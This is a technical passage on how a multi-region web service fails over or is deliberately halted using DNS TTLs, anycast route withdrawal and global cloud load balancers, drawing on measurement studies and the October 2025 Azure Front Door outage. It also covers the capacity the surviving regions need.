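A very short TTL speeds up failover for resolvers that respect it, but it also delays more user requests, because each expired answer means another lookup before the request can start. *Cache Me If You Can* (Moura, Heidemann and colleagues, 2019) reports that longer TTLs cut lookup delay for one country's top-level domain from 183 to 28.7 milliseconds. APNIC's *Stop using ridiculously low DNS TTLs* (2019) describes a simulated cache, tested with more than 1.5 million real queries, in which 47.4% of the queries arrived after the stored answer had expired and required another lookup.

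*Decoupling DNS Update Timing from TTL Values* (Afek and Litmanovich, 2024) reports that nearly all repeated DNS lookups are wasted, since fewer than 0.2% of responses differed from the previous one for the same name.

A short TTL also makes a service more dependent on its name servers. In October 2016 an attack overwhelmed Dyn, a company that ran authoritative name servers for many large websites. Afek and Litmanovich describe how sites with short TTLs, including Twitter, Netflix and Reddit, were affected almost immediately because resolvers dropped the stored answers and couldn't get new ones. A long TTL would have kept them reachable for part of the attack, but it also keeps wrong answers in caches longer. In 2019 a faulty DNS update made several Microsoft services unreachable for hours because nobody could remove the wrong answer from resolvers around the world.

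Afek and Litmanovich propose a way for resolvers to store an answer for a very long time and still drop it soon after it changes. When an operator changes a record, the authoritative name server reports the name to a central database. Every resolver fetches the list of recently changed names from that database once a minute and deletes them from its cache. The next query for one of those names triggers a fresh lookup. In the worst case, a resolver drops the old answer 66 seconds after the change, regardless of the TTL: 2 seconds for the report, 60 until the resolver next fetches the list, and 4 to fetch it and delete the names.

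The idea depends on most names changing rarely. In a sample of 200 domains, 83% changed their address less than once a month on average. For example.com with a 60-second TTL, the proposal would make failover slightly slower, at 66 seconds. But it would let the operator keep nearly that speed while resolvers store answers for weeks, which cuts lookups and protects against an attack like the one on Dyn. The resolvers' owners would have to adopt it, though, and according to the proposal they gain less than the owners of names do. The basic version also doesn't reach the caches in browsers and other programs.

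Engelbart and colleagues have built a prototype in which name servers push each change to the resolvers that have subscribed to it. This removes the one-minute wait, but name servers and resolvers would have to keep track of many open subscriptions.

### Deleting the name to stop the service

An operator who wants to halt example.com could, without any health check, delete its address records so that the authoritative name servers stop returning A, B and C. If the edit takes about 30 seconds to reach all the name servers and the TTL is 60 seconds, resolvers that follow the TTL should drop the old addresses within about 90 seconds.

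Many names lead to an address in two steps, so how quickly a deletion takes effect depends on which record the operator deletes. In an example from Bhowmick and colleagues, the record for www.reddit.com points to a second name run by the CDN Fastly, and resolvers may cache that record for 3,600 seconds. The second name's address record has a TTL of 60 seconds. If somebody deleted only the first record, a resolver could keep using its cached copy for up to an hour and get a fresh, working address every minute. Deleting the second record would take effect within about a minute, but the CDN controls that record.

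Google and Cloudflare have web pages where anyone can clear a name from their public resolvers' caches, one name at a time. These pages don't affect the thousands of other resolvers, including those that extend TTLs. RIPE Labs warns that resolvers that extend TTLs also keep phishing and malware sites reachable after their names have been removed.

The home studies are a better guide to a halt that relies on DNS alone than to failover. In normal use the old address usually still works, so nothing prompts a device to look up the name again. The same is true in a DNS-only halt, because A, B and C are all still running and every stored address leads to a working backend. In a failover, region A is down, and the failed connection may prompt a new lookup. During a DNS-only halt, connections like the ones Allman saw, made more than five hours after the DNS record expired, would still succeed, and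 connections already open would last until either end closed them.

Some programs never look up the name. Yu and colleagues could not match 12% of the traffic they recorded to any DNS lookup. About half of that was probably file sharing and similar traffic between users' own machines, but the causes they list for the rest include addresses written directly into software. If a customer's program contains the address of region B, deleting example.com does not affect it. For everyone else, the deletion takes effect only when the last cache between them and the name server drops the old answer. Until then, the backends have to be switched off or blocked to keep those users out.

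## Anycast: moving traffic by withdrawing a route

Anycast avoids the caches that slow down DNS failover because the address stays the same when traffic moves. Suppose regions A, B and C of example.com all announce 192.0.2.0/24, a prefix of 256 addresses, and every user connects to 192.0.2.44. If A stops announcing the prefix, even a program with the address written into its code reaches B or C instead.

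### What happens when a site withdraws

A router often has several routes to the same prefix, each from a different neighbor. It forwards packets along the best one and keeps the others in memory. An internet provider near A might have a short route to 192.0.2.0/24 that ends at A and a longer one that ends at B.

When A withdraws the prefix, the provider's router deletes the short route to A and switches to the route to B. It announces this route to its own neighbors, which compare it with the routes they already have and may switch too. The next packet from one of the provider's customers arrives at B, with no change on the customer's device.

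Some packets get lost because the routers inside a large network don't all switch routes at the same moment. *The Effects of iBGP Convergence* (Schmid, 2025) describes how a withdrawal briefly leaves some routers without any route to the prefix, so they drop traffic for it.

### Sites that fail without withdrawing

If A's servers crash while its router keeps announcing the prefix, users in A's catchment get no reply. A fresh DNS lookup doesn't help because it returns the same address. Withdrawing the route automatically when the servers fail prevents this, although a safeguard of this kind took Facebook's name servers offline in October 2021.

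A withdrawal can also get stuck inside the operator's own network. Cloudflare's *BGP zombies and excessive path hunting* (2025) describes a router that had not fully processed a withdrawal. Other networks kept sending it traffic that no machine behind it could handle any more, and the packets looped between two internal addresses.

In a power cut, A's router can't send a withdrawal, so its neighbors have to detect that it is gone. If a cable connects the two routers directly, the link goes down and the neighbor can end the BGP session at once. At an internet exchange, many networks connect through a shared switch, and the neighbor's link to that switch may stay up. The neighbor then deletes A's routes only after hearing nothing from A for a set period, called the hold time. The BGP standard's suggested hold time is 90 seconds, though many networks use shorter times or a separate protocol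 that detects a failed neighbor within about a second.

### How fast anycast failover is

Zhu and colleagues measured anycast failover on the real internet with PEERING, a testbed that lets researchers announce prefixes from sites in several countries. They announced a test prefix, waited an hour for routes to settle, then withdrew it from one site at a time to simulate a failure.

For each site, the researchers chose 50,000 addresses within 50 milliseconds of it to stand in for users, spread over more than 20,000 networks in total. After the withdrawal, they pinged each address about every 1.5 seconds for about 600 seconds. They sent the pings from a site that was still up, using a source address from the test prefix, so each reply went to whichever site the routing system currently chose for that prefix. They recorded where each reply arrived.

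They measured reconnection time and failover time. Reconnection time runs from the withdrawal to the first reply that reaches another site. Failover time runs from the withdrawal until the target settles, meaning it no longer changes sites or loses contact. Under anycast, both had medians of roughly 10 seconds. Most targets changed sites once or twice between reconnecting and settling, usually without becoming unreachable again. This would rarely disrupt a short web request, but a long download might break off and have to restart.

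Cunha, Zhu and colleagues report an even faster median anycast failover, under 2 seconds, in *Columbia University Community Measurement Resources*, a newer set of slides from the same group. By then the testbed had gained 32 sites in the data centers of the cloud company Vultr, with about 6,000 neighboring networks. If the new test used those sites, that could explain the difference, because more routers would already have had a route to another site.

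Both results count from the moment the site withdraws its route, so they leave out detection time. If a local check takes 15 seconds to detect that A's servers have failed, the median user regains service after about 25 seconds using the older figure, or 17 using the newer one. For a neighbor that must wait for a 90-second hold time to expire, anycast is no faster than Route 53 with its standard health checks and a very short TTL.

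### Why a withdrawn unicast route lingers

Withdrawing a prefix that only one site announces takes much longer. Zhu and colleagues searched public BGP archives for cases where a very large content company withdrew a unicast prefix. For each network that feeds the archives, they measured the time until its last update about that prefix. The median was about 100 seconds and the 90th percentile was 400 seconds. Their own withdrawals from PEERING gave very similar results.

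The delay comes from a process called path hunting. Suppose only A announces the prefix, through a provider P. Networks X and Y both connect to P and to each other, and each passes its routes on to the other. X then has two routes, one through P and a spare through Y and then P. When P withdraws its route, X switches to the spare, even though it also leads to A. Y may do the same with its spare route through X, in which case the two networks briefly send packets back and forth. They both delete the prefix only after exchanging another round of updates.

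With thousands of networks, routers have many more spare routes to try, and they limit how often they send updates. Cloudflare notes that the BGP standard recommends at least 30 seconds between updates to a neighboring network, so 100 seconds allows only three or four rounds of updates.

Anycast shortens the search because some of the spare routes are valid. Once a router picks a route to B or C, its packets reach a working site, even if routers further away are still trying dead routes.

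### Techniques between unicast and anycast

Operators may still prefer unicast, despite its slow failover, because anycast takes some users to a distant site. With unicast, each region has its own prefix, so the operator of example.com can use DNS to choose the region for each user. Several techniques try to combine this control with fast failover.

One approach is to add a covering prefix, a larger block that contains the smaller one. Region A announces 192.0.2.0/24 as before, and all three regions also announce 192.0.2.0/23, which is twice as large. Routers always choose the most specific prefix that contains an address, so users of A's addresses normally reach A. Once the /24 is gone, routers follow the /23 to B or C. Zhu et al. described this idea to colleagues at three major CDNs, all of whom expected it to improve failover.

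In the experiments, failover to the /23 was much slower than anycast. A router that still has a dead route to the /24 uses it instead of a working route to the /23. Even a router that has deleted the /24 may forward a packet to one that hasn't, where the packet gets lost. Users of A's addresses therefore have to wait for path hunting to end.

Cloudflare ran into the same problem with customers who use its network only during attacks and withdraw their prefix from it afterwards. In a test with spare addresses, most major networks took about six minutes to fall back to the covering prefix. Cloudflare has seen other cases last more than ten minutes, with packets looping between large providers. It attributes part of the delay to its thousands of neighbors, which give routers more dead routes to try. When a less well-connected network withdrew the smaller prefix instead, the stuck route lasted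 only about 20 seconds.

For planned moves, Cloudflare recommends announcing a prefix of the same length from the new location, waiting a few minutes, and only then withdrawing the old announcement, so that routers always have a valid route to the exact prefix. A sudden power cut leaves no time to make the new announcement first.

B and C can also start announcing A's prefix after the failure, as soon as monitoring detects that A is down. Zhu and colleagues call this reactive anycast. New announcements reached the median network in under 10 seconds, and the median failover took about 10 seconds, two seconds longer than with ordinary anycast. Adding a covering prefix as a backup sped up only the fastest 20% of failovers and made the slowest ones much slower.

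Reactive anycast changes the routing of every site during an emergency. Cunha and colleagues warn that this could turn a local failure into a widespread one.

B and C can also announce A's prefix in advance but make their routes less attractive. Each BGP route lists the networks it passes through, and routers tend to choose routes with shorter lists. B and C can lengthen their lists by repeating their own network's number a few times, which is called prepending, so fewer routers use their routes while A is up. Failover took about 5 seconds longer than with anycast when the other sites added three repetitions. Increasing that to five added another 20 seconds at the median, because routers tried more of the dead routes first.

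Prepending gives only partial control because routers compare other things before path length. Most PEERING sites attracted around 60% of the nearby targets that ordinary anycast would have sent elsewhere, but one site in Seattle attracted only 6%. Many networks preferred another route for business reasons, such as a link to a paying customer, and ranked that above length. Zhu and colleagues expect large CDNs to do better, since they connect to the same big networks in many places. Large operators still use prepending to steer users. In *AnyPro*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues present a system for choosing how many repetitions to use across a large anycast network, where users often reach a different site from the one the operator expects.

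Cunha and colleagues rate the techniques on control over which site users reach, availability after a failure, and safety, which is low if a failover requires risky changes to the routing of working sites:

| Technique | Control | Availability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicast with DNS | High | Low | High |
| Covering prefix | High | Medium | High |
| Prepending | Medium | High | High |
| Anycast | Low | High | High |
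| Reactive anycast | High | High | Low |

They conclude that the trade-off is fundamental, and that anything built on DNS and BGP must give up some control, availability or safety. The experiments suggest that for fast failover, routers need a valid route to A's exact prefix that leads somewhere else. If B and C announce that route in advance, some users will take it while A is still working, which reduces control. If they wait until A fails, they have to change the routing during the failure, which is less safe. A covering prefix avoids both problems but brings back the slow search through dead routes. According to the slides, special deployments that bypass DNS and BGP can meet all three goals, but they don't work for every user.

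### Where the traffic goes

In *SPARC*, Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) measured where a failed site's users go by announcing a prefix from the 32 Vultr sites and withdrawing it from one site at a time. They then pinged 404,957 addresses in 61,061 networks to find which site each one now reached. Across 29 such outages, the four sites nearest to the failed one received a median of 67% of its addresses.

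The rest could end up far away. When Amsterdam withdrew its route, 15% of its addresses moved to Mexico, although London, Frankfurt and Paris were all still up. Some of the affected networks had exchanged traffic with the testbed directly in Amsterdam. Without that link, they reached it through a provider that connected to the testbed at only a few sites, including Mexico. Even within Europe, addresses did not always move to the nearest site. When Warsaw withdrew its route, its nearest neighbor, Stockholm, received 2% of the addresses, while Amsterdam received 40%.

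Most users would hardly notice such a move. The median delay rose by 14 milliseconds. The delay fell for a fifth of the addresses, because the failed site hadn't been their fastest, and rose by at least 100 milliseconds for 14%. These figures are based on addresses rather than traffic, so they don't measure how much load each surviving site would have to carry.

Shreedhar and colleagues also withdrew sites one after another, in order of distance, to imitate a spreading blackout. With Amsterdam, London, Frankfurt and Paris all withdrawn, a quarter of Amsterdam's addresses were routed to sites more than about 8,200 km away, compared with about 2,500 km while one of the nearby sites was still up. An operator who shuts down sites in sequence would get the same result. Each withdrawal sends users to more distant sites, but they still have service until the last site is withdrawn.

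### Broken connections and route flipping

An anycast routing change can drop open connections, because the new site has no record of them. This is a common objection to anycast, but it hardly matters when A is dark, since connections to A are lost anyway. It is a stronger objection when routes change while every region is working.

Wei and Heidemann (2017), in *Does Anycast Hang up on You?*, measured how often anycast routing switches users between sites. They used data from more than 9,000 measurement devices around the world, which sent queries every four minutes to 11 of the anycast services that run the DNS root. In about 1% of the combinations of device and service, the device changed sites every 10 minutes or less on average, while in the other 99% it kept reaching the same site for hours or days.

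Instability tended to persist for the affected 1%, and 80% of the unstable combinations remained unstable for more than a week. Some routes seemed to change with every packet, which suggests that equipment on the path was spreading packets over several links that led to different sites. *Does Anycast Hang up on You (UDP and TCP)?* (Wei and Heidemann, 2018) found cases in which this made TCP connections time out. A user on such a path might be unable to use example.com at all, and the operator would find it hard to work out why.

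Flipping has become more common. *Characterizing Anycast Flipping* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the root server analysis and found that, among devices that had collected data throughout, the unstable share rose from 0.8% in 2016 to 3.2% in 2024. The paper also tested an anycast CDN by opening 50 TCP connections from each of many home devices. In 33% of the 18,294 combinations of device and CDN address, the connections reached more than one site, and sometimes as many as nine.

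Flipping rarely disrupts open connections, because packets within a single TCP connection almost always reached the same site and only separate connections went to different ones. The effect is mostly delay. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 20 popular websites, where each connection had a 50% chance of an extra 50-millisecond delay, the first content appeared about a tenth of a second later at the median.

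Large routing shifts seem to come mainly from the operator's own changes. *Rediscovering Recurring Routing Results* (2025) examined five years of routing to one of the DNS root services and found it relatively stable except when the operator added or removed sites. Google uses what Berenberg and Calder call stabilized anycast, in which load balancers at each edge site handle the connection resets that unstable routes can cause.

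Unlike a DNS change, withdrawing A's route also stops packets on open connections from reaching A. This breaks those connections, which is useful to someone who wants to stop a service.

### Removing the address altogether

Withdrawing the route at A only moves users to B and C. To make 192.0.2.44 unreachable, A, B and C must all withdraw 192.0.2.0/24, and every site must also withdraw any covering prefix. If the covering /23 is still announced, routers fall back to it within minutes and packets start arriving again.

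Covering prefixes are common enough that anyone planning a shutdown should look for them. Zhu and colleagues examined the prefixes that contained the web servers of very large content companies in April 2021. Of the most specific prefixes that the companies announced themselves, 39% also had a covering prefix from the same company. The share ranged from 12% to 95% across companies.

If example.com uses reactive anycast for a prefix that only A announces, B and C will automatically start to announce it within seconds of A's withdrawal. To prevent this, the operator has to switch off reactive anycast before A withdraws the route.

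Once all the announcements are gone, no valid route remains and networks begin path hunting, as they do for a unicast prefix. Based on the measurements above, the median network would take around 100 seconds to delete its last route, and one in ten would take more than 400. Most users should lose the service sooner, because their packets can reach A only through a network that connects to it directly, and those networks receive the withdrawal first. After that, packets following a dead route elsewhere on the internet reach a router that drops them or sends them back.

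Some withdrawn routes last much longer. For *A First Look into Long-lived BGP Zombies* (2025), Xygkou, Chariton and colleagues announced 96 IPv6 prefixes a day to more than 1,700 neighboring networks in June 2024 and withdrew each one after 15 minutes. They then searched the routing tables of hundreds of routers for routes that remained, excluding three routers that had unusually many. After 90 minutes, 6.6% of the prefixes still had a route on at least one router, and after three hours about 2% did.

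One prefix remained stuck for about eight and a half months in total. It disappeared from all the monitored tables and came back twice, although nobody had announced it again. This can happen when a router that still has the old route restarts a session with a neighbor and announces everything in its table. Chariton (2026) reports in *Hunting stuck routes with the BGP Clock* that signs of stuck routes appear hundreds of times a day across the internet. A 2024 addition to BGP should help by letting a router end a session when the neighbor has stopped accepting its messages, but not all router makers support it yet.

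A stuck route can't restart a service by itself, because packets still need a working path into A. The risk arises when the stuck router connects directly to A and A's backends are still running. Cloudflare plans a change that would increase this risk on its own network. It wants to be able to deliver traffic to a customer even if the traffic arrives because of a stuck route for a withdrawn prefix. That helps a customer who is moving traffic elsewhere, but it also means that withdrawing the prefix may not block all access to the customer's running servers.

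An operator also can't withdraw the route to a single IPv4 address, because most networks ignore prefixes smaller than a /24. Withdrawing 192.0.2.44 means withdrawing the other 255 addresses in its block. If the address belongs to a cloud provider, the others may serve other customers. The provider would then have to take those customers' services offline too, or block example.com at the machines that receive its traffic.

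## Global load balancers: choosing a region behind one fixed address

Traffic to a cloud provider's address often goes to the proxies of a global load balancer. A proxy reads each request, so unlike a router it can separate example.com's traffic from other customers' traffic at the same address.

When region A goes dark, the proxies send requests to another region. The address of example.com stays the same, so no stored DNS answer has to expire. Anycast alone also keeps the address fixed, but routers pick a site without any data on how healthy or busy its servers are.

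### One request through Google Cloud's load balancer

When a customer near region A opens a product page on example.com, the packets arrive at a nearby Google edge site, where a system called Maglev spreads connections across the proxies. Google runs these proxies in two layers, as Google Cloud's *Request distribution for external Application Load Balancers* explains.

The first-layer proxy decrypts the request and uses the page's path to choose a group of backends. It then picks the region with the shortest round-trip time, unless that region is full. It considers only regions where the operator has set up backends with a capacity above zero.

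The request then goes to a second-layer proxy in the chosen region, here A. This proxy receives the health check results and forwards the request over a new connection to a healthy server, by default in its own zone if possible. If A has no healthy servers, the proxy may pass the request to a second-layer proxy in B or C. Google Cloud warns that transfers between second-layer proxies don't cover every pair of regions. It advises operators who want to empty a region to set its capacity to zero instead of making its servers fail their health checks, so that first-layer proxies exclude the region from the start.

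The operator defines capacity as requests per second or server utilization. If region A's limit is 100 requests per second and 150 arrive, about 50 overflow to the next closest region with room. The limits are targets that regions can exceed. When every region is full, Google Cloud spreads the excess evenly, so demand 20% above total capacity puts each region 20% over its limit.

Failing servers can also cause overflow. According to Google Cloud's *Advanced load balancing optimizations*, the load balancer first moves requests to the remaining healthy servers in the same group. By default, it starts using another region when fewer than 70% of the group is healthy. If A has a single group of ten servers, it can lose three without sending traffic elsewhere, but the loss of a fourth may push some to B. The proxies switch independently, so some may already be using B while others still use A.

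Requests on their way to A when it loses power may fail. The proxy allows 4.5 seconds to set up a connection to a server. If the attempt ends in one of three gateway errors, the proxy by default retries once, but only if the request has no body, as when a browser fetches a page. It never retries POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. A customer loading a product page might notice only a short delay, while one who has just pressed "pay" gets an error. Retrying the payment in B could charge the customer twice, because A may have taken the payment before it went dark.

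The customer's connection ends at the first-layer proxy, so it can survive the loss of A. By default the proxy keeps an idle connection open for 610 seconds, and the next request on it goes to B.

Operators can restrict overflow with a setting called traffic isolation. In "nearest" mode, a full region no longer overflows, but an unhealthy one still does. In "strict" mode, requests fail if the closest region can't serve them, so switching off A would also cut off the users near A. But Google Cloud describes strict mode only for load balancers built on Envoy, so it probably isn't available for the global public-facing kind described here.

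### How AWS, Azure and Cloudflare compare

AWS Global Accelerator gives each customer two anycast addresses on separate equipment. If a network blocks one, users can still connect through the other, so blocking the service requires blocking both. The operator registers endpoints in each region behind these addresses, such as A's regional load balancer.

For a regional load balancer, AWS Global Accelerator reuses the health checks the operator has already set up on it. It checks directly registered servers every 30 seconds by default, or every 10 if the operator chooses, according to AWS's *EndpointGroup*. AWS advertises that Global Accelerator can remove an unhealthy endpoint from service in less than a minute and that changes spread within seconds.

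Azure Front Door checks the backends from each of its edge sites, every 30 seconds by default, and counts only an HTTP 200 response as a success. With more than 210 edge sites, a backend could receive over 420 checks a minute, although Microsoft notes that sites without real traffic check less often. A backend is considered healthy if at least x of its last n checks succeeded, where the operator sets x and n. With n = 4 and x = 2, a backend that has been passing every check must fail three in a row before Front Door considers it unhealthy, which takes between 60 and 90 seconds plus the timeout. Microsoft doesn't advertise an overall reaction time.

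| | Google Cloud | AWS Global Accelerator | Azure Front Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested by | Google's internal checkers | The regional load balancer's own checks, or Global Accelerator | Each edge site |
| Default interval | 5 s | 30 s for servers registered directly | 30 s |
| Time to detect a failure | Up to 15 s (calculated) | Under 1 minute (advertised) | Depends on n and x |
| Open connections when the operator moves traffic away from a working region | Stay with their backend | Stay until either side closes them | Requests in progress finish under the old settings |

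Cloudflare's load balancer uses the majority rule described earlier. When traffic passes through Cloudflare's proxies, the address users connect to stays fixed, as with the other three. In DNS-only mode, Cloudflare returns the address of a healthy region, so cached answers again delay failover.

The products also respond differently when an operator tries to take a region out by hand. Global Accelerator has a "traffic dial" for each region, which sets the percentage of traffic the region accepts. Suppose the operator sets A's dial to zero, leaves A's servers running, and later shuts down B and C. AWS's *How failover works for unhealthy endpoints* explains that failover ignores the dial, so users go back to A.

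Each endpoint also has a weight, and failover skips endpoints with a weight of zero. But if Global Accelerator finds no healthy endpoint with a weight above zero after trying the three closest regions, it sends traffic to a random endpoint in the region closest to the user. As AWS describes the rule, that endpoint could be a working server that the operator had given a weight of zero. Azure Front Door also keeps sending traffic when every backend fails its health checks, passing requests to each in turn.

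### Separate regional stacks or one global stack

A global load balancer can sit in front of the whole service or in front of each of its parts. Berenberg and Calder compare the second design, the global stack, with the older practice of running a complete, separate copy of the service in each region and joining the copies by DNS.

With separate copies, the DNS service tests only the entrance to each region. The operator has to build a check that combines the health of everything behind that entrance, and the result applies to the whole name. If example.com/video breaks in A, the combined check fails, and DNS sends shoppers away from A even though the shop there still works.

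In a global stack, each part of the service has its own health checks and fails over separately. If the payment service breaks in A, the shop pages in A send payments to B and otherwise carry on as before.

Berenberg and Calder consider the global stack the cheapest way to run a worldwide service with very high availability. Regions share their spare capacity, and each needs only one zone. DNS shares capacity less well because it counts lookups, and one lookup may lead to a single page view or thousands of requests.

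DNS failover is also too slow for the strictest availability targets. A service that promises 99.999% availability can be down for about 5.25 minutes a year. Route 53 can take up to 154 seconds to redirect users with standard checks and a 60-second TTL, so two failovers would use up almost all of that time for the users who wait longest.

On the other hand, separate copies share less that can fail, and they can even run on different clouds. A global stack depends on the load balancer and on a database that every region can use, and a fault in either can take down the service everywhere. Berenberg and Calder describe how Google tries to limit this risk by changing software and settings one zone or region at a time.

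They also list loss of manual control as a drawback of putting an anycast load balancer in front of regional copies. With DNS, an operator can easily withdraw a region that passes its checks but doesn't work properly. This objection is weaker now because operators can do much the same with Google's capacity setting, but they still can't choose which edge site a user reaches.

Google sells global load balancing and employs both authors, so their cost comparison deserves some caution. But they are open about the main risk, which materialized at Microsoft four years later.

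A global stack also makes it harder to stop one region. If the operator blocks public access to A's shop pages, A's payment servers may still be working for customers in B and C. Shutting down the load balancer between the parts may not stop this traffic either, because in some designs each server balances its own outgoing requests. According to Berenberg and Calder, these servers can keep using old addresses and health data when the global system fails.

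### The Azure Front Door outage of October 2025

On October 29, 2025, Azure Front Door failed around the world. A series of customer configuration changes triggered the failure when two versions of the control plane processed them into data that the proxies couldn't handle safely. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) gives Microsoft's own account of what happened next.

Microsoft sends new settings to a few edge sites first and continues only if those sites stay healthy. The faulty data passed every stage because it caused a crash only later, when a background process on each server cleaned up old settings. By then the data had reached edge sites worldwide and overwritten the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for emergencies. The crash took down the process that managed each server's proxies, along with the proxies themselves.

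The outage lasted almost eight and a half hours, from 15:41 UTC until 00:05 the next day, according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a notice from an affected customer. InfoQ (2025) lists Microsoft 365, Xbox Live, the Azure Portal and thousands of customer websites among the services disrupted. Recovery was slow partly because each crashed server had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which took about 4.5 hours.

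ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) found failures scattered around the world rather than confined to one region, with broken edge sites next to working ones. Some connections failed within about 10 milliseconds, while others timed out after several seconds or returned an error. The requests failed at the edge, before reaching the customers' backends. Traffic from the broken sites then moved to the working ones and overloaded many of them. Running example.com in three regions would not have helped, because all three were behind the same proxies.

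Microsoft moved its management website, the Azure Portal, off the failed Front Door layer at 17:26 UTC, an hour and 45 minutes after the outage began. A customer could have done the same by pointing its DNS name straight at its backends, if they accepted direct public traffic and its DNS service still worked. The change would have taken full effect only after the old DNS answers expired.

Customers couldn't fix the problem within Front Door. During the rollback, Microsoft blocked all changes to the service, including customers' own, according to a status message reposted in IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft Azure* (2025). The block lasted until November 5 while Microsoft added safeguards. During that week, the operator of example.com could not have stopped its service by adding a deny rule in Front Door.

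The outage is the closest thing to a real test of switching off a global load balancer. It cut off a huge number of users without anyone touching the backends, so the proxy layer is an effective place to stop a service. But the shutdown was incomplete, because some requests still got through working edge sites, and Microsoft restored one important service by another route long before the proxies recovered.

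Microsoft's repairs make a repeat less likely, but they also make the layer harder to stop. If the managing process crashes now, the proxies keep serving traffic with the last good settings and can't accept new ones. A deny rule sent to a server in that state would have no effect until the process recovered. Microsoft has also set up a second, independent fleet for its critical services, with automatic failover. Shutting down the first fleet would therefore move those services' traffic to the second.

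### Refusing requests at the proxies

To halt example.com, the operator can add a rule that makes the proxies refuse every request for it. Google's load balancer supports Cloud Armor, a filter that can do this, and Front Door has a similar firewall. One rule covers A, B and C. It also stops users with old DNS answers and programs with the address written into their code, because they all reach the same proxies. Switching off only the backends might leave some pages online on a service like Front Door, which can store copies of web pages at the edge.

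The rule still has to reach every edge site. Customer settings on Front Door used to take 5 to 10 minutes to spread. After the outage Microsoft slowed this to about 45 minutes, and in December 2025 Tiwari and colleagues wrote that they were working to bring it closer to the original time. Deleting the DNS name can be faster, taking effect for most users in about 90 seconds with a 60-second TTL, so an operator in a hurry could do both.

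A deny rule may also leave existing exchanges running. Front Door lets requests in progress finish under the old settings. On Google's load balancer, a WebSocket (a connection that stays open for messages in both directions) can last up to 24 hours. A request filter checks only the request that opened the connection, so a customer in a live chat with the shop could keep chatting after the rule takes effect. Shutting down the backends ends these connections.

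The larger gap is any path that avoids the proxies. According to Google Cloud's *Backend services overview*, backends don't need external addresses. If example.com's servers have none, users on the internet can't connect to them directly. But if region B's servers have a public address, anyone who has it can try to bypass the proxies, and a single DNS change could send every customer there. A second load balancer in front of the same servers would have the same effect. The deny rule halts the service only if the backends' own firewalls block all traffic except from the proxies that enforce it.

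## What the surviving regions can and cannot take over

DNS, anycast and global load balancers can each send example.com's customers to B and C when A goes dark. Whether B and C can serve them depends on how busy those regions already are and on what the operator copied there before the failure.

### What traffic steering moves

A region's workload consists of new requests, open sessions, stored data and running jobs. When a region fails, traffic steering moves new requests, and it moves open sessions if users reconnect. It does not move stored data or running jobs.

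New requests are the easiest to move because any server with the right software and data can answer them. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook moves traffic out of a failing data center. Each of Facebook's entry sites has a setting for the share of requests it forwards to each data center. Engineers set that share to zero for the failing one, and the change reaches the load balancers in less than a minute.

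A session, such as a live chat, depends on the server that holds its state. If A loses power and the customer's device reconnects to B, anything held only in the memory of A's server, perhaps a half-filled shopping basket, is lost. To move sessions out of a data center that is still running, Facebook first directs new sessions elsewhere, then restarts the programs on the original servers to force users to reconnect. In a test, this took about an hour for a messaging service, compared with ten minutes for ordinary web traffic. Facebook spreads out the restarts because setting up a session takes a lot of computing power, and too many reconnections at once could overload the other data centers.

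A surviving region can take over stored data only if it already has a copy. In a common arrangement, a primary database in A accepts all changes, and replicas in B and C copy them. When A goes dark, a person or a program promotes the replica in B to primary. That replica is usually slightly out of date, because waiting for a distant region to confirm every change would slow each order. If B's copy is two seconds behind and the shop takes 50 orders a second, about 100 orders are missing after the switch. If A has only lost contact with B and still accepts orders, the promotion leaves two databases with different orders, which is a good reason to let a person make the decision.

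Dropbox has this problem with its metadata, the records of which files exist and who owns them. According to *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness* (Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham, 2022), the lag between regions makes a sudden, complete loss of the primary region very hard to handle. Dropbox therefore planned for disasters in which the primary region is about to fail but is still running.

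Running jobs, such as training an AI model, have no user request to redirect. Suppose example.com charges its subscribers in a job that runs every night in A. If A goes dark halfway through, a scheduler outside A has to restart the job in B, using a copy of the data. If the job saves its progress outside A every hour, it loses up to an hour of work. If it saves nothing, it starts from the beginning and may charge some subscribers twice.

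### How much room the other regions need

Suppose n equal regions each run at a fraction u of their capacity, so that together they carry a load of n × u. If one fails and its traffic splits evenly, each of the others carries n × u / (n − 1). This must not exceed 1, which gives a limit on the normal load:

highest safe load = (n − 1)/n

The load has to stay below this limit at the busiest hour of the day, since A may fail then.

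| Number of regions | Highest safe load | Load after losing one, from 60% | Load after losing one, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 120% | 160% |
| 3 | 67% | 90% | 120% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% | 107% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% | 100% |

Suppose regions A, B and C can each serve 1,000 requests a second. At 60% load, they receive 1,800 requests a second in total. After A fails, B and C get 900 each and can serve them all. At 80% load, the total is 2,400, so B and C get 1,200 each. Together they can't serve 400 of the 2,400, or one in six.

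An uneven split of traffic lowers the limit. In the tree of DNS records described earlier, B takes over all of A's users. At 60% load, B would receive 1,200 requests a second while C stayed at 600, so B would be overloaded even though the two regions together have enough capacity. In the example where half of all DNS answers contain A's address, losing A doubles the traffic to B and C, so neither should normally run above 50%.

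If a service must survive the loss of k of its n regions at once, the limit on each region's load falls to (n − k)/n of its capacity. With three regions and two losses, that is 33%, and the operator pays for three times the capacity that its users need at the busiest hour. The operator could try to rent more servers in B and C after region A fails, but other cloud customers who have lost region A may be trying to do the same.

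### How overload spreads

At 120% load, B receives 1,200 requests a second and serves 1,000, so its queue grows by 200 every second. After a minute, 12,000 requests are waiting and a new one takes 12 seconds to reach the front. Many customers will have given up or reloaded the page by then, so B wastes capacity on answers nobody is waiting for.

Rejecting the excess keeps the queue short, but customers try again. If everyone whose request fails retries once, B receives about 1,690 requests a second and still serves only 1,000.

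The health checks can then make the overload worse. Suppose the health page waits in the same queue as the shop pages. After ten seconds of overload, the wait exceeds the two seconds Route 53 allows for a status code, and B starts to fail its checks. If B becomes unhealthy before C, Route 53 answers all new lookups with C's address, and C could soon receive 2,400 requests a second. C then fails its checks as well. With all three regions unhealthy, Route 53 goes back to returning all three addresses. If it splits the answers evenly, a third of new lookups return the address of the dark region, which can't respond. The load on B and C falls towards 800 requests a second each, so they recover, pass their checks and receive too much traffic again.

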